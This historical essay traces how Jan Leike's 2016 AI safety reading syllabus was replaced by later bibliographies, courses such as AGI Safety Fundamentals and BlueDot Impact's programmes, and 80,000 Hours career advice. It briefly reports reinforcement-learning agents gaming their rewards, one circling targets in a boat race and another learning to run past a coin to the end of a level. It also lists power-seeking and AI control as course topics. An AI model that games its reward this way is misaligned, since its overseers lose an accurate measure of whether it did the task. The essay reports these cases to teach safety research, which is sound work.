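Leike preferred a first degree in mathematics and computer science, but thought physics or neuroscience would not be wasted if the student also learned the relevant mathematics. He advised students to choose harder courses over easier ones. For their thesis, they should look for a good supervisor with time for them, not the most famous one. He suggested a theoretical topic, and one that interested the supervisor, since that would bring more feedback. Ideally they would finish a master's degree with at least one paper at an international conference, even if it took longer. They would then do a doctorate and move into safety in its last one or two years.

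He listed 15 academic groups where students could apply for internships or doctoral places, including Stuart Russell's at Berkeley and others at Cambridge, Oxford, Montreal, Toronto, Stanford and MIT. He also listed Google DeepMind, Google Brain, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory, FAIR. He left out MIRI, possibly because it did not award doctorates, even though its staff wrote half of the agendas he listed. He did recommend MIRIx workshops, the local events that MIRI sponsored.

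The path is long. A student who started university in autumn 2016 would have turned to safety in 2023 or 2024 and finished in 2025, assuming three years for a bachelor's degree, two for a master's and four for a doctorate.

Leike defended the delay in his interview with Wiblin and Harris. He said people who tried to become independent safety researchers early on tended not to be very successful, and many were in too much of a hurry to get to safety work. He also thought people worried too much about doing ordinary AI research in the meantime. He cared about the skills a doctorate teaches, such as finding a question and carrying out a project, not the degree itself.

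He gave no figures for the independent researchers, and the comparison may be unfair. People who could get a doctoral place or a job at DeepMind had less reason to work alone, so the independent researchers may have started with weaker preparation or less support.

He told students to choose a mathematics course over an applied one, but his own experience fits that advice only in part. He had moved to empirical work, where he said researchers need linear algebra and statistics but usually don't have to be good at proving theorems. His theoretical training had not stopped him from changing direction, but that doesn't show it was the quickest preparation for the work he ended up doing.

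### The engineering route

Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had proposed a different test of whether someone was suited to the field. As Leike described it to Wiblin and Harris, the person reimplements the models in some recent papers and sees how quickly they can do it, whether their results match, and whether they have fun. Leike put more weight on being obsessed with unsolved puzzles and explaining new ideas clearly. DeepMind employed research engineers to help with the programming, which left its researchers more time for conceptual questions.

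Their answers differ partly because they concern different jobs. Leike himself said that a research engineer did not strictly need a doctorate, but he had not mentioned that job in the syllabus. The only alternative it gave to a doctorate or a master's was Google's AI residency, which was harder to get into than a top graduate school.

In November 2018, 80,000 Hours filled the gap with a guide to entering AI safety through machine learning engineering, written by Catherine Olsson, an engineer at Google Brain. Olsson had started a doctorate on computational models of human vision before taking a job at OpenAI. The same month, 80,000 Hours released an interview with her and another engineer, Daniel Ziegler, titled "PhD or programming?"

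80,000 Hours' current advice is much closer to Olsson's route. Its staff last revised the career review *AI safety technical research* in 2025 or later, judging by the name used there for Britain's AI Security Institute. In the review, 80,000 Hours tells strong software engineers that they could apply for some research jobs immediately, even without a background in machine learning. It also rates mathematics as much less important to learn than programming and practical machine learning, which is nearly the reverse of Leike's priorities.

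The employers it quotes mostly ask for evidence of skill. DeepMind's safety team said it would probably want to interview a prospective research engineer who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours, which is close to Amodei's test. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to meet anyone who could, with a few weeks' work, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. Both statements are undated and may be several years old, so they are weak evidence about hiring in 2026.

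A doctorate still matters for people who want to choose the research questions and lead a team. According to 80,000 Hours, the vast majority of research leads have one, although some engineers become leads without it and the two roles are becoming less distinct at some large companies. Getting into a doctoral programme has also become harder. Leike suggested having at least one conference paper, while the career review says a top-20 programme would probably expect something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference.

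A doctorate in safety itself avoids the late switch that Leike recommended, but it has drawbacks. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, written by someone with experience of a German doctoral programme in AI safety, warns that many papers never influence the companies or officials they are meant for. The writer calls these views "somewhat hot takes" and is less confident that they apply in other countries.

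How soon AI will transform society also affects the choice. 80,000 Hours thinks this could plausibly happen by the end of the 2030s, but advises people to give more weight to whether a particular doctorate suits them than to timelines, partly because they can do useful research during it and leave if AI progress speeds up. Qureshi's summary of a podcast episode considers timelines as short as a couple of years and describes a plan for moving within months into work on AI risk, including many jobs besides research. On those shorter timelines, someone who started a doctorate in late 2026 and finished between 2030 and 2032 would be far too late if they switched to safety in their final year.

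## How other lists and courses replaced it

The first replacement was a bibliography that UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI published in December 2016, four months after the syllabus. 80,000 Hours later recommended it over its own reading list. The Center had opened that August with a $5.6 million grant from Open Philanthropy, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Bensinger reported in *MIRI December 2016 Newsletter* (2016) that MIRI and a number of safety researchers helped compile the bibliography.

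### The Berkeley bibliography

The *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* has more than 200 entries in 14 categories. Three categories cover background in mathematics and AI, and another has general overviews of the risks. The cybersecurity category has no entries, only a note that they are coming. Seven categories cover technical safety problems: corrigibility, theoretical foundations, human oversight, preference inference, reward engineering, robustness and transparency. The last two are cognitive science and moral theory.

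The compilers explained why each category mattered, often with an example. For preference inference, they described a robot that is told to keep the living room clean and locks everybody out so that they can't make a mess. Nobody could write down every rule needed to prevent this kind of mistake, so researchers hoped that machines could infer the rules from what people do. For transparency, they described a doctor who is surprised by an AI system's diagnosis and needs an explanation to judge whether it is right. Leike's reading list had no section on either subject.

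Each entry also has a priority from 1, the highest, to 5, and readers could hide everything below a level they chose. About two dozen entries have priority 1. They include the deep learning and reinforcement learning textbooks from Leike's list, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and two of Leike's four research agendas, *Concrete Problems* and the one by Taylor and colleagues. The other two agendas and Hutter's book have priority 2. Andrew Ng's introductory machine learning course and its lecture notes are the only mathematical background entries with priority 1. A student who read the priority 1 entries first could therefore put off game theory, which Leike had counted among his main subjects.

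The compilers probably started from Leike's list. Both lists contain the misspelling "McKay" and assign the same chapters of Russell and Norvig, Hutter and Goodfellow. Leike described Michael Nielsen's *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* as "more entry-level" straight after listing the harder book by Goodfellow and colleagues, so the comparison was clear. The bibliography repeats those words after Nielsen's title, but the book before it is Bishop's, so the comparison is unclear. Most of the textbooks the two lists share also lack the short descriptions that the compilers wrote for many other entries, as if someone had pasted them in together. Bensinger did not name the researchers who helped, so Leike may have supplied the entries himself.

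### Krakovna's shorter list

Victoria Krakovna chose about three dozen readings for her own list, based on their relevance or brevity, and left out textbooks. She kept updating the list into 2017. It began with articles on why the problem matters, followed by overviews, including three of the agendas Leike had listed. Then came papers grouped by problem, such as learning what people value or building systems that let people interrupt them. One paper describes a program that scored more points in a boat-racing game by circling and hitting the same targets than by racing properly.

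She skipped safe exploration, distributional shift, adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network). She considered these areas less neglected and referred readers to the Berkeley bibliography for them.

A student could finish her list in a few weeks and learn what safety researchers worried about, but not how to do the research.

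### From a reading group to a course

Reading lists did not help people who had nobody to ask. In 2020, newcomers to AI safety typically worked through years of online forum posts or asked researchers to explain the basics one-on-one. The only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. New members couldn't tell whether they needed to know machine learning, and many got lost and stopped coming. Experienced members had to keep explaining the same ideas.

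In November 2020 one of the local organisers talked about this with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, who offered to write a curriculum. Ten leaders of AI safety groups from around the world tried it between January and March 2021, in two groups of five led by Ngo and Evan Hubinger.

For the next round, that summer, the organisers took applications online. They expected about 50 and received around 260. They accepted 168 people and found 28 facilitators. About 120 participants attended at least three-quarters of the sessions.

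Some people in the field doubted that a course was a good idea, arguing that anyone serious could already find the material and that working through it alone was a sign of a good researcher. The organisers replied that even very able people lose a lot of time assembling their own curriculum and may miss important work. Other critics feared that more talk of human-level AI would inspire people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. The organisers pointed out that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, they also thought a small course could add little to the attention AI was already getting. The objection was stronger in 2021, when they could not yet make that second argument.

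Half of the participants, 83 people, answered a survey at the end. About 42 percent had become more worried about AI, 5 percent had become less worried, and most of the rest had not changed their minds. On average, they said they were 10 percent more likely to pursue a safety career than before. They estimated their earlier likelihood from memory, and people who had dropped out were probably less likely to reply, so the true effect may have been smaller. Some participants found the readings too philosophical, and many remained confused about central ideas. A few groups gradually lost all their participants.

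### The course in 2022

By late 2022, Ngo had settled on eight weeks of reading, counting an optional introduction, followed by a project. The organisers put participants with similar knowledge in groups of four to six. From week 1, each group met its facilitator for 90 minutes a week, after about two hours of preparation.

| Week | Topic | Some of the content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (optional) | Introduction to machine learning | neural networks, reinforcement learning |
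| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | what it might be like and when it might arrive |
| 2 | Goals and misalignment | faulty rewards, unintended goals, power-seeking |
| 3 | Threat models and types of solutions | how AI could cause a catastrophe |
| 4 | Learning from humans | imitation, human feedback |
| 5 | Decomposing tasks for better supervision | dividing up work that is too hard to check |
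| 6 | Interpretability | reading the inner workings of a network |
| 7 | Agent foundations, AI governance, and careers in alignment | logical induction, international cooperation |
| 8 (four weeks later) | Projects | presentations to the group |

In week 2, students learned that an AI system can go wrong even if its reward is right. In one experiment, researchers trained a program on a video game in which it earned its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. It had learned to go to the end of the level, which had earned the same reward in training. In the boat race, by contrast, the score was a poor measure of what the designers wanted.

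Week 5 dealt with tasks that people cannot easily check. OpenAI researchers had trained a model to summarise whole books by summarising short passages first, then combining the summaries. A person could check one step without reading the whole book. In another proposal, two AI systems argue over a question and a person decides which is telling the truth. Students tried a simple version of this.

Agent foundations, the subject of one of Leike's four agendas, took up about a third of one week of the course. Students read an introduction and chose one of three short pieces on particular results. A later version of the course dropped agent foundations.

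Ngo could also correct the curriculum quickly. In late 2021 a former participant pointed out that the required readings for week 2 now assumed that advanced AI would pursue large-scale goals. Ngo agreed and swapped in a reading that argued for that claim.

### Eight weeks with each

Suppose two students with the same degree start in the same week. One follows the syllabus at a chapter a week, beginning with Sutton and Barto, and the other takes the 2022 course. The syllabus hours are a guess based on eight hours for each chapter and its exercises.

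| | Syllabus | Course |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | about 64 hours | about 27 hours, plus a lecture |
| Needed at the start | linear algebra, calculus, statistics | basic statistics and mathematical notation |
| Admission | open to anyone | by application |
| Safety reading | none | seven weeks |
| Regular contact | none | three to five other students and a facilitator |
| Able to do afterwards | solve small reinforcement learning problems | explain and question the main safety arguments |

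The course took some people longer than planned. In summer 2021, participants spent an average of 4.8 hours a week on it. A student using the syllabus might have some contact with others, since 80,000 Hours coached some of its readers and Leike recommended workshops, but the student would have to arrange it.

After eight weeks, the first student could work out the best policy for the can-collecting robot but might never have read a paper on AI safety. Leike intended students to learn the technical methods before reading those papers. The second student would know what the field was debating but be unable to contribute much.

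The course was a quicker way to find out whether the subject appealed. Someone following Leike's route could have been well into a doctorate before finding out. One participant in 2021, who had been considering safety work for five years, decided during the course that it was the wrong career, at least for the time being.

### Learning to do the work

Ngo wrote that the curriculum did not aim to teach practical programming or machine learning, and referred people who wanted those skills to other courses. One of the organisers later explained that teaching machine learning would take weeks or months of full-time work, far more than a few hours a week allowed. Participants got a little practice through a four-week project, on which they were expected to spend at least ten hours, with beginners training a simple network. Ngo suggested that people with a lot of experience reproduce Leike's backflip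 method on a simpler task.

Other programmes taught these skills full time or in more depth. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit in Berkeley, ran a machine learning bootcamp called MLAB. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote a deep learning curriculum, which 80,000 Hours considers very challenging without a mentor. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) based a taught programme on it. The Center for AI Safety made a course for students who already knew machine learning, which covered making systems robust and detecting when something is wrong. MATS paired people with experienced researchers, most of whom worked on experiments.

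People no longer had to learn everything from one guide. They could learn the arguments in a discussion group, programming at a bootcamp and how to do research from a mentor, often without starting a doctorate. But they had to be accepted at each stage, whereas anyone could read the textbooks Leike listed.

### The courses 80,000 Hours recommended in 2024

80,000 Hours made three recommendations in the April 2024 notice above Leike's text. The first was to use the curriculum of either the alignment or the governance course from AI Safety Fundamentals, as Ngo's programme was later called.

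Its organisers had founded a nonprofit, BlueDot Impact, in August 2022 to run the courses. BlueDot Impact counts 400 participants in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, although the later totals probably include people studying biosecurity. It has since moved AI Safety Fundamentals onto its own website. A March 2026 copy of the governance page, saved by Longterm Wiki, has a welcome message for visitors from the old site.

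BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* has replaced the alignment course. As of late 2026, it is free and takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks, in online groups of about eight. Like the 2022 course, it covers training from human feedback, interpretability and ways of supervising work that people can't easily check. The main topics now also include testing models for dangerous behaviour, and AI control, which means preventing harm even if a model is trying to cause it. Students need to know roughly how companies train language models, and BlueDot considers a two-hour introduction enough preparation.

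BlueDot Impact recommends taking its 25-hour *AGI Strategy* course first. Afterwards, people who can program may apply for a 30-hour project with a mentor. All three together take 85 hours, about as long as eleven textbook chapters at the pace assumed above. The governance course is now called *Frontier AI Governance*, takes 40 hours and is also free.

BlueDot Impact's staff now also look for promising students during its courses and introduce them to employers, and the organization has awarded $12.6 million in grants, by its own count. It has raised $71 million and says more than 10,000 people have taken its courses, with hundreds now working to make AI go well. It is hard to know how many of those hundreds would have done so anyway, because people who apply are already interested.

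Ngo's eight-week format is still used elsewhere. BlueDot Impact (2026) lets other groups reuse its materials, largely without asking. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) describes an eight-week programme that a student group at MIT ran under the old name in summer 2026, with no work for members between meetings.

### The list from a closed organisation

Another recommendation was a collection of resources from AI Safety Support, a charity that helped people enter the field. The charity had closed in July 2023, nine months before the notice, according to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*. That page lists $425,000 in funding for the charity, nearly half of it from the Future Fund, which collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022.

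*Shutting down AI Safety Support* gives burnout and a lack of money as reasons for closing the charity. It had run out of funds while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that was also short of money. A donor who could have paid for another year held back because they took the delay as a sign that the fund had concerns about the charity. The charity's founder learned the real reason for the delay only after announcing the closure.

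The collection continued after the organisation closed. Linsefors, who says she maintains it sporadically, last updated it in December 2024. She tells newcomers who feel overwhelmed to contact a volunteer group, AI Safety Quest, or to follow only the highlighted links. The collection still includes all four of Leike's agendas, among much newer work, and the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in April 2024. It is useful for looking something up, but a beginner would struggle to tell which parts are current.

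### 80,000 Hours' own guidance

The remaining recommendation was the reading list in 80,000 Hours' article on AI risk. The organisation still refers people to that list, and in June 2025 it added a more practical page for people who want to learn the skills for technical research. A copy of that page in Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours technical AI safety upskilling resources* includes ARENA's materials, Hilton's curriculum and BlueDot's alignment course. It also links to lists of research problems from Anthropic, Redwood Research and Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

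In its longer career review, 80,000 Hours still puts general skills before safety, as Leike did, but it starts with programming. It then suggests mathematics, basic machine learning and finally safety, through videos, podcasts and courses. Like Leike, it tells people to solve problems instead of just reading. For basic machine learning, it mostly recommends online courses and lectures, and its only textbook from Leike's list is Nielsen's, the "more entry-level" one.

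80,000 Hours has not kept all of this up to date. An August 2026 copy of the review still uses the name AGI Safety Fundamentals and recommends its alignment course, which was no longer among the four courses BlueDot said it was running in February. As late as September 2025, 80,000 Hours also listed the 2016 syllabus among the highlights of its archive on technical safety research. BlueDot Impact's *Contributing to AI safety*, the last unit of a short alignment course, includes the 80,000 Hours job board among its resources.
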